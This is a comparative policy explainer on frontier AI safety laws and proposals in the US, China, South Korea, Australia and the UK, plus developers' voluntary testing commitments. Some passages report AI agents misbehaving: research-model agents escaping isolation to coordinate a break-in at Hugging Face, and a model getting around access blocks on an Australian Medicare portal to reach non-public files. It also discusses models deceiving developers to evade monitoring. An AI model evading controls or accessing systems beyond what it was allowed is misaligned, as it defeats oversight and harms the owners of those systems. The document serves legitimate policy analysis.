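In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would create federal transparency rules for frontier developers and override state laws on model development. The override would last three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The article also quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. No one has formally introduced the draft, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

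The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a later bill with Obernolte as its sponsor, resembles the state laws. In its July text, large developers would publish a framework, report on each new model, send the Commerce Department summaries of internal-use risk every three months, and report incidents within 72 hours. It is stricter than the state laws in several ways:

- The department would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year.
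- A company would count as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would include some heavily funded start-ups that fall below the states' revenue threshold.
- The department would receive an unredacted copy of every document that a company published with redactions.
- Each day of a violation would count separately, with a maximum fine of $1 million a day. A report that arrived 30 days late could therefore cost up to $30 million.

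Trahan released a revised version on 19 November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it sets a federal floor for AI legislation and adds a new category of catastrophic risk, from AI that can train a more powerful successor by itself. A floor is normally a minimum that states may exceed, so California could probably keep stricter rules under this version, but not under the June draft.

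The main argument for an override is that one federal report is simpler than three state reports with different deadlines. The main argument against it is that enforcement would depend on a single federal department, and if that department lost interest, no state could step in. The July text partly addresses this objection by letting state attorneys general receive the incident and internal-use reports and sue developers.

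Neither proposal had become law by early December. Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and their supporters would then have to reintroduce them.

In preparation for a federal law, all three states let developers meet at least some state duties by following an equivalent federal standard, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. California allows this for incident reporting. The Illinois bill allows it for the whole act, but only if the federal standard also requires equivalent independent audits. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it breaks state law.

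### Three laws from one template

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes the three state laws as an apparently coordinated set, to which California contributed transparency, New York added an oversight office and Illinois added an audit.

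| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework from January 2028 |
| Published | Framework, and a report on each new model | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Sent privately | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Same | Same |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
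| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other legal duties | Same | Same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Illinois details on publication and redaction come from the engrossed bill. Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) confirms that the enacted law includes the framework, the internal-use summaries and the 72-hour deadline. The law also requires developers to send incident reports to the state's attorney general, who alone can enforce it, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

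New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. New York has already opened its registration. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the Illinois law also prevents cities from making their own AI rules, so Chicago could not add its own reporting requirements.

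### What developers publish

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, how the developer responds to incidents and how it makes sure its staff follow the framework. The developer must review the framework every year.

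A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. How much the report covers depends on the company's size. A start-up that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP but has little revenue doesn't have to mention any tests, and only has to give basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company.

A large developer must also report summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and anything else it did to follow its framework. A system card containing this information meets the requirement, so companies that already publish detailed system cards have little extra to write.

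The law doesn't specify how detailed the summaries must be. A developer might satisfy it by writing that it tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, found that the model stayed below the company's risk threshold, and used one outside evaluator. Readers would not know which tests the company ran or how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities. An EU Model Report for the same model would have to explain the methods and include samples of the model's answers.

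California gives the public a stronger right to information than the EU does. It requires large developers to publish a summary with every release, while the EU Code requires one only where it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. However, the EU's AI Office receives much more detail than California officials do.

A developer that redacts a published document must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. It must keep the full version for five years, but SB 53 doesn't require it to send that version to the state. An official who suspects that a company has labelled an embarrassing result a trade secret may therefore not have the full version to compare with the published one.

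### Which incidents count

California and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

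The last kind doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such deception.

This list is narrow because three of its four items require harm to have already happened. If a criminal group copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft to California until someone was hurt. By then the group could have been running the model without safeguards for months. A signatory to the EU Code would have to report the same theft within five days. The federal FRONTIER Act would also cover theft and loss of control without any injury, at least in its July text.

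The Hugging Face break-in shows why this wording matters. Narayan (2026) writes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The agents, mostly copies of an unreleased research model, were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and coordinated the attack.

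California's law has no exemption for research before release. It applies from the start of a frontier model's training, and its incident form must ask whether the incident involved internal use. If the research model was above the compute threshold, OpenAI therefore couldn't rely on the argument that may protect it in Europe. But there are no reports that the break-in physically hurt anyone, so it would probably be reportable only under the category for deception. The test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, which suggests that the exception for tests doesn't apply. The agents escaped OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear that they deceived the company, because a model can escape controls without misleading anyone.

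For incidents that do count, Illinois sets a much shorter deadline than California. If a developer discovers on 20 March that its model has caused a death, it must report to Illinois by 23 March and to California by 4 April. In Illinois, the reporting period begins once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's law refers only to discovering the incident, which might give a cautious company more time to investigate before the period begins.

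Both states require faster reporting when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

California's first incident report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the model was in internal use. The developer can amend it later, so the time needed to find out what went wrong doesn't justify giving developers 15 days. A better argument for the longer deadline is that lawyers may need time to decide whether a model's behaviour really shows a higher catastrophic risk. But that applies to few incidents, and a company could file early and correct the report if it turned out to be wrong.

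### Regular reports on internal use

The state laws treat a model as deployed once the developer makes it available to a third party for use. A company that keeps its strongest model for its own staff therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report on it. Yet Narayan notes that developers often run models internally that are more advanced than the ones they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

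SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months by default, which makes them the closest thing in US law to a regular assessment report.

Suppose a company assesses a new model in January and, from 1 February, lets all its researchers use it to write code, run experiments and help train its successor. If the next summary is due on 31 March, California officials will learn of the assessment about eight weeks after wide internal use began. In Europe, the AI Office might learn only that the company plans a more capable model, and only if a report on another model was due.

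The duty has important limits:

- **The company can choose the schedule.** It may replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing. California doesn't have to agree, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department's approval.
- **SB 53 doesn't say how often to assess.** A company has to summarise only the assessments it has made. Its framework must explain how it manages internal risks, including models that get around oversight, but the company decides how often to check for them.
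- **The contents are open.** The law doesn't require test scores, a description of methods, or a list of the internal models.

In the example, the company might promise in its framework to assess a model only before first giving staff wide access to it. If the company then trained the model further in April and connected it to new tools, it might not assess the model again, and the June summary could contain nothing new. A good framework would require a new assessment after changes like these. Because frameworks are public, California officials could see if one lacked such a rule, but SB 53 doesn't give them the power to require it.

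The summaries are confidential. The office must limit access to staff who need to know, and the reports are exempt from California's public records law. Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to be frank about a weakness in a model that nobody outside the company has seen, but independent researchers can't tell whether a summary is thorough.

Narayan proposes that New York share its confidential reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would most help states without such a law, since California and Illinois will receive their own summaries. But each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, so it would be sensible to share first with states whose staff can interpret the reports.

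### Disclosure instead of prescribed tests

In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have set up a broader system for preventing catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, and SB 53 builds on their June 2025 report. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* similarly describes the law as requiring transparency rather than limiting what models can do, in the hope that disclosure will inform future policy.

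Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a developer that skips a biology test promised in its framework. Before the law, the developer mainly risked embarrassment. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

One weakness is that a company can change its promises. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and its reasons. If it dropped the biology test on 1 June and released a model on 10 June, the public might not see the new framework until 1 July. The release report would have to summarise the tests the company did run, so an attentive reader might notice the missing one, but customers would already be using the model.

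In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The EU Code deals with this problem by setting general standards for tests. The FRONTIER Act would let officials update minimum requirements by regulation, which is much quicker than amending a law.

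In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also support SB 53 as a first step. They describe a dilemma for legislators, who may lock in bad policies if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 addresses this by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and the government checks their claims.

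The researchers say California still needs better ways to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that could take over AI research and rapidly improve itself. They also list decisions that will shape how the law works, including which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and which incident reports officials should examine first. Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in these decisions, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.

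The first two gaps are related because both limit what officials can verify. The office reviews incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no right to test a model or inspect a company's records, and it won't hear about most near misses. If officials receive only short summaries and reports of the worst events, they will have little evidence for checking a company's claims. More detailed frameworks would help, because officials could then compare what a company promised with what it reported.

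Complying is probably a small burden for leading developers. According to SB 53's findings, the major companies had already published frameworks voluntarily. They can also reuse their system cards. Overlap between the states adds some work. A developer covered by all three laws would owe 12 internal-use summaries a year on the default schedule, but it could presumably send much the same document to each state. The burden is heavier for a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue and has no safety team, although such a company arguably needs one.

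The penalties are also small for the largest companies. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.005% of revenue, compared with the EU's limit of 3%. A company that stood to earn tens of millions of dollars from releasing a model a week early would have little financial reason to finish a promised test first, although it could be fined for each violation and a court case would bring bad publicity.

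The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that the three laws together move the United States toward a system comparable to the EU's AI Act. Their general structure is similar, as both require frameworks, reports at release and incident reports by set deadlines. But the regulators' powers are very different, since the European Commission can evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale.

Other states may copy the template. The think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, sees an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and cites further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. California is already considering stronger rules. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, reports that on 18 November Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight, a power to order emergency shutdowns and a cap on AI that improves itself.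 Hashim and colleagues report that governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature on these recommendations from January. Baseline standards would end the reliance on what each company chooses to promise, but Newsom's plan would need new legislation.

### What has become public so far

Developers' frameworks and system cards are public, but the law keeps the internal-use summaries and individual incident reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell from public records how many companies have filed or whether they met the deadlines. New York and Illinois have no record yet because their laws have not taken effect.

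From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for reports from whistleblowers, and the Department of Technology must advise whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. Illinois's first incident report is due two years later.

California's incident report will combine the cases and leave out the companies' names. Because few companies train models of this size, officials may have to omit many details to prevent readers from guessing who was involved. If the report lists no incidents, that could mean the models caused no serious harm, developers failed to report incidents, or events such as a theft of model weights fell outside the definition of an incident.

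## What do China, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom require or propose?

China and South Korea already require assessments. In November 2026, Australia's government announced a plan to require them, and a committee of the British House of Commons called for new rules. China gives the most exact testing instructions, specifying the number of questions and the pass marks, but its tests mostly check whether a model's answers are acceptable, not whether the model has dangerous abilities.

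### China's filing before a public launch

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file the service. In practice, this requirement covers almost any public chatbot. The company sends its assessment and supporting material to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials try out the service themselves before accepting the filing. An app that runs on another company's filed model needs only a simpler registration.

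China's filing requirement works much like a licence, because a developer can't open a chatbot to the public until the filing is complete. In the EU, a developer can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to approve it.

The duty to file depends on whether the public can use the model, not on training compute. A start-up has to file for a small public chatbot, but a company that trains a very large model and gives it only to its own researchers does not. There is therefore no equivalent of California's reports on internal use.

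A technical standard describes how companies should do the assessment. The first version was the *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* of February 2024 (TC260-003). Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 as GB/T 45654-2025. The "T" means that the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but it exists partly to support filing, so a company that ignored it would be taking a risk. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

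### What the Chinese standard counts as a risk

The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. The company writes its own test questions and must include a minimum number for each type.

| Group | Types | Examples | Questions per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting people to overthrow the state, promoting terrorism, pornography | At least 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender, age or health | At least 50 |
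| Commercial violations | 5 | Revealing trade secrets, infringing intellectual property | At least 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | At least 20 |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers from a medical or financial service | At least 20 |

The main question bank must have at least 2,000 questions and cover every language and every kind of output that the service offers. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130, so the company chooses the topics of the other 870.

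The company also needs two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse. The other contains questions it should answer even though they touch on sensitive subjects, such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", or gender and health. Without the second bank, a model could do well by refusing to discuss politics at all.

Companies must update all three banks at least once a month. This makes it harder to prepare a model for a fixed list, but the company that trains the model also writes the questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, recommends keeping test questions out of the training data.

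### One service that passes and one that fails

The company draws random test questions from its question banks. People check the answers to at least 1,000 questions from the main bank, and software such as keyword filters checks the answers to at least 1,000. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 types of risk. The company also samples at least 300 questions from each of the smaller banks. The results for the two services below are invented.

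| | Pass mark | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, checked by people | At least 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 937 | 985 |
| Acceptable answers, checked by software | At least 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 929 | 990 |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | At least 285 of 300 (95%) | 288 | 299 |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | At most 15 of 300 (5%) | 12 | 24 |
| Result | | Pass | Fail |

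Service B gives fewer unacceptable answers than service A, but it fails because it refuses 8% of the questions it should answer. Its developer would have to reduce these refusals and test it again. Neither the EU Code nor the American state laws set a limit on unnecessary refusals.

A service must meet all four marks, and the standard has other requirements. For example, a company may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful. In a manual check of at least 4,000 items of training data, 96% must be acceptable. The company must also repeat its safety assessment after any important update to the model.

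The pass marks apply to averages over all the types, which can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a model gives an unacceptable answer to every question about promoting terrorism and handles everything else perfectly. If terrorism accounts for 50 of the 2,000 questions in the main bank, the model scores about 97.5%. If it accounts for 20 of the 500 questions that the model should refuse, the model refuses about 96% of them. It would usually pass both tests, although officials might notice the problem when they try the service. A separate pass mark for each type would prevent this, but 20 questions are too few for a precise score.

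It is also unclear how strictly companies follow the standard. In a note on its English translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation's text, CSET questions whether the more demanding measures can be enforced, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how fast they update their models.

### Content tests and capability tests

A model can do well on the Chinese test and badly on the EU Code's tests for dangerous capabilities, or the reverse. The Chinese test measures what a model tends to write when someone asks it a question, while the Code's tests measure what it could do for someone determined to misuse it.

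The Chinese test counts a refusal as acceptable because it contains no forbidden content. If a model knows how to grow a dangerous pathogen but has learned to refuse such requests, the test won't reveal that knowledge, but a capability test run on a version that doesn't refuse would. A weak model that knows almost no biology but insults people from a particular province could fail the Chinese test, even though a capability test would show nothing worrying.

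None of the 31 types explicitly covers weapons of mass destruction, hacking or loss of control. A company could include questions about making a bomb under terrorism, national security, or the general category of content that other laws prohibit. But the test examines one answer at a time, so it would not show whether an agent could break into a hospital's network over several hours, or whether it would try to avoid being switched off.

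A 90% pass mark is also much easier to defend for offensive text than for help with a weapon. If a chatbot defames someone in one answer out of a hundred, the victim can complain and the company can correct it, but a single accurate answer about making a nerve agent could be enough to cause a disaster.

In other respects, the Chinese standard is broader than the EU's list of four compulsory risks. It always covers discrimination and privacy. For sensitive services it also counts inaccuracy as a safety risk, which the EU and American rules for general-purpose models largely do not. But it sets no separate pass mark for accuracy, and assessors mainly check that the company has technical measures to improve accuracy. A medical chatbot that gave a grossly wrong answer to one question in 20 could still meet the standard's 90% pass mark.

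The Chinese approach has practical advantages. Provincial officials can check many services against the same figures, and a company knows before it files whether it has met them. An EU official who reads a Model Report has to judge whether the tests were good enough, which takes more expertise and leaves more room for disagreement.

Newer Chinese documents address severe risks. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025, covers the risks that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and that people could lose control of it. Two months earlier, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. Both documents are guidance that gives companies and officials a common list of dangers, but neither adds a capability test to the filing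 process.

### The scholars' draft AI law

In March 2024, a group of Chinese legal scholars proposed a law that would go further. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contains 96 articles. It is an academic proposal with no legal force, but it is of interest because some of its contributors are close to policymaking. They include an engineer from a government research academy, and the first-named contributor, Zhang Linghan, is also listed among the drafters of the 2025 standard.

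Article 42 of the draft would require AI developers and providers to assess security risks before they offer a product or service, and again after any significant change. The assessment would cover bias, effects on the public interest and individual rights, ethics reviews, and whether the safeguards are effective and suit the level of risk. Developers and providers could do the assessment themselves or hire another organisation, and would have to keep the report for at least three years.

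Stricter duties would apply to "critical AI". Under Article 50, this would include foundation models (general-purpose models that other products build on) above a level of computing power, parameters and use that the scholars left blank. Article 54 would require developers and providers of critical AI to assess it at least once a year, fix any problems and report to the authority.

If a company released a critical model in January and made significant changes in April, July and October, it would have to do at least four assessments that year. But Article 54 requires a report only for the yearly assessment, so officials might not see the others unless they asked. The draft would let them inspect records, test critical AI at random and commission outside audits. California's SB 53 gives officials none of these powers.

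Article 77 is the closest in subject to Western laws on the most advanced models. It would require developers of general AI (AI with broad abilities that people can apply in many fields) to align it with human values, assess its safety regularly and report the results. For serious violations of the law, Zhang and colleagues propose fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover, compared with the EU's limit of 3% for general-purpose models.

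Article 95 of the draft exempts free and open-source AI from the whole law. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so the law might not apply to some of the country's most capable models. There is an economic case for the exemption, since open models are cheap for other companies to adopt and build on. But it would also remove the duty to test models that can't be recalled once their weights are published. The EU does not exempt open-source models from its strictest duties.

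As of early December 2026, China has no general AI law. Since January 2026, its Cybersecurity Law has contained a provision on AI that calls for better monitoring and assessment of risks but doesn't prescribe any tests. The filing system therefore remains the main compulsory check on a Chinese chatbot before launch.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the American laws. Its safety duties apply to AI systems above a training-compute threshold, which the government's decree sets at 10^26 FLOP, the same figure as in California and New York. The decree also sets conditions on how advanced and how risky the system is.

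Under Article 32, a company with such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and must submit the results of both to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative, who handles these submissions.

The act doesn't list catastrophic risks or specify tests, and leaves the details to the ministry. A submission could resemble a full EU Model Report or a short American summary, depending on what officials ask for. Unlike the state laws, the act doesn't require companies to publish a safety framework, so the public is less likely to notice a weak submission.

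The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and a company that neglects its safety duties faces one only if it also disobeys an order to correct the problem. The government promised a grace period of at least a year, so the first fines could come in late January 2027 at the earliest. For a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, such a fine matters far less than its relationship with the ministry and its reputation with Korean customers.

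### Australia's planned duties

Australia had no special rules for frontier developers on 18 June 2026, when an OpenAI model broke into part of a government website. While researching public spending on medicines, the model got around blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and reached files that were not public. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), ministers said that the model had obtained no personal details and that the data had since been published. The public did not learn of the breach until September.

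In an October letter to the prime minister, an Australian parliamentary committee on AI recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. That condition would not affect a company that trains its models in the United States and only sells them to Australians. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents.

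On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new regulator and six duties for frontier companies that operate in the country. They would have to:

- maintain security controls during development and after release
- manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- report incidents quickly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- follow updated standards as the technology changes.

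The regulator could impose significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government argues that the rules will build trust and attract investment.

The duty to allow independent evaluation would go beyond the American state laws, which require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but leave the choice of tests to the company. How much it adds will depend on details the government hasn't settled. An evaluator would learn little from two days with the public version of a model, but could find dangers the company missed if it had a month with a version that doesn't refuse requests. The law will also have to specify who chooses and pays the evaluator, and whether a bad result can delay a release.

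The first duty could help with a problem seen in Europe, where lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers models still in testing. Australia's plan explicitly covers security during development. If the incident duty also covers development, a company would have to report an agent that breaks into a government website even if the model behind it is not on sale.

None of this is law yet. When the government announced the plan, it had not published a bill, penalty amounts or a date for introducing legislation, and it promised further consultation. In July, the Prime Minister of Australia said in *AI in Australia's interests* that standards for large data centres and AI training should become law early in 2027, but the government announced the frontier duties later, and they may follow a different timetable.

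The government also accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare incident. Two of them commit it to considering, but not necessarily adopting, compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time and changes to criminal law, which could include an offence of failing to prevent harm. The parliamentary committee's final report, published later in November, made more than 40 recommendations and also called for a safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

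The plan may not become law quickly. Before the November announcement, Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, criticised the government for regulating technology in a slow and fragmented way. The government had spent two and a half years consulting on compulsory guardrails for high-risk AI, then dropped them with almost no explanation. Those guardrails would have covered fairness and accountability in high-impact uses across the economy. The new plan applies only to frontier developers, so it would not replace the guardrails even if Parliament passed it in full.

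### The United Kingdom and *Guardrails for growth*

The UK's AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced public testing bodies in the world, but no law requires developers to work with it or give it access to their models. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release, and they warn that its access is under threat.

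In September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked which reporting requirements apply to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments are still sufficient. Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described existing law as "patchy and confused", with no single body to coordinate it. The report focused mainly on discrimination, privacy and redress, which tests for catastrophic risk largely do not cover.

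*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, contains the most detailed criticism of the voluntary system. The committee, whose members come from the Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat parties, praises the institute but points out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. If the institute found that a model could help with an attack on a power grid, the developer could disagree and release the model anyway.

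The committee identifies ten gaps in British rules. Five concern assessment and its consequences, and for each of these another jurisdiction already has a rule the UK could adapt.

| Gap in the UK | Existing rule elsewhere |
|---|---|
| No legal power to obtain access to a model | The European Commission can demand access and run its own evaluation |
| No safety evidence required before release | Signatories of the EU Code must finish a full risk assessment before release |
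| No compulsory incident reporting | New York and Illinois will require most reports within 72 hours |
| Too little control over internal use before release | California receives regular summaries of the risks |
| No power to restrict or halt a release | The Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn |

The committee also wants stronger safeguards for releases that a developer can't reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. This is the opposite of the exemption that the Chinese scholars proposed.

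The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's argument is partly economic. It believes that people and businesses will adopt AI widely only if they trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. One objection is that strict rules could slow adoption, because developers might release their models later in Britain or not at all. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and the committee acknowledges that they are outside the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it would have much less influence over what a company does in a laboratory in California. The committee therefore also wants an international convention on AI safety, and sees the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 as an opportunity to secure one.

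Heaton (2026), in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*, noted in late September that ministers had been promising a law on the most powerful models since 2024 but had not yet introduced a bill. A select committee can't change the law, but ministers normally have two months to respond to its reports, so a response to this committee's report is due in January 2027.

Legal powers could also make companies less open with the institute. Companies may be willing to show it unfinished models and discuss the models' weaknesses partly because it can't punish them. If it could fine them or block a release, their lawyers might advise them to share only what the law requires. Australia's plan might limit this problem by giving the power to punish to a new regulator that works with the country's AI Safety Institute, although companies would still expect the regulator to hear about serious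 findings. A British law could guarantee access for the institute's testers and leave penalties to another body. This would probably preserve more of the present cooperation than turning the institute into a regulator.

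## What testing have developers promised voluntarily?

Before any law required it, developers promised to test their models for dangerous abilities. They have signed joint pledges, written their own safety frameworks and agreed to let the US government test models before release. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump. None of these promises carries a stated penalty, although California can now sue a large developer that breaks its published framework.

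| Promise | What it covers | Who sees the results | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Weapons, hacking, self-copying and societal harms | The public, in a report on each major model | No stated penalty |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Severe risks, measured against thresholds the company sets | The public, without sensitive details; governments may see more | No stated penalty |
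| Company frameworks | Mainly weapons, hacking and AI that improves AI | The company's leaders; the public, through system cards | The company decides, unless a law applies |
| US government testing, 2026 | Mainly hacking ability | Federal officials and the developer | No stated penalty, but the government has used other powers |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Capabilities, alignment and unintended access to other systems | A committee of the company's board | No stated penalty |

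### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that both staff and outsiders would red-team their new models. The testers would check whether a model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hack computer systems, copy itself or cause societal harms such as bias. The companies also promised to publish a report on each significant new model and to share information about risks with governments and one another.

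The commitments applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and others already available. They didn't specify how long testing should last or what result should stop a release, so a company could meet them by red-teaming a model for a few days and then releasing it whatever the testers found.

The Biden administration saw the pledge as a step toward law. When it announced the pledge, it also said it was preparing an executive order and would seek bipartisan legislation, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The order, issued in October, required developers to report their red-teaming results until Trump revoked it. Congress never passed the legislation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on safety practices and shares information, according to Akin's *White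 House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*.

The companies meant the pledge to last until regulations on the same issues took effect. It arguably still stands at the federal level, but later promises have largely replaced it.

The sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 included Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Zhipu of China and Mistral of France. They promised more than the White House group had. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and publish all this before a summit in Paris in February 2025. If it couldn't keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or release the model. The companies could set the thresholds wherever they liked and withhold some commercially sensitive details from the public.

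Not every signatory published a safety framework in time, but legislators adopted the idea, and the EU Code and the three state laws all require large developers to write one. The Code also retains the commitment to hold back a dangerous model, while the state laws let the company decide whether to release it.

### How a threshold triggers a safeguard

Companies' own frameworks work much like the risk tiers in the EU Code. When a model reaches or nears a threshold, the company must add safeguards before releasing it or, for the most dangerous abilities, before developing it further.

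OpenAI's release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 is an example of this process. The company's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting important software flaws.

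OpenAI tested the model with hacking contests, known software flaws and attacks on simulated networks. It found no definitive evidence that the model could automate an attack from start to finish, but it couldn't rule this out. It therefore treated the model as High for hacking, which it had not done with any earlier model.

The framework requires a model at this level to have adequate safeguards before release. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, monitored how people used it, and sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. Security professionals who needed the full model for their work could get access by verifying their identity. OpenAI then released the model to paying customers.

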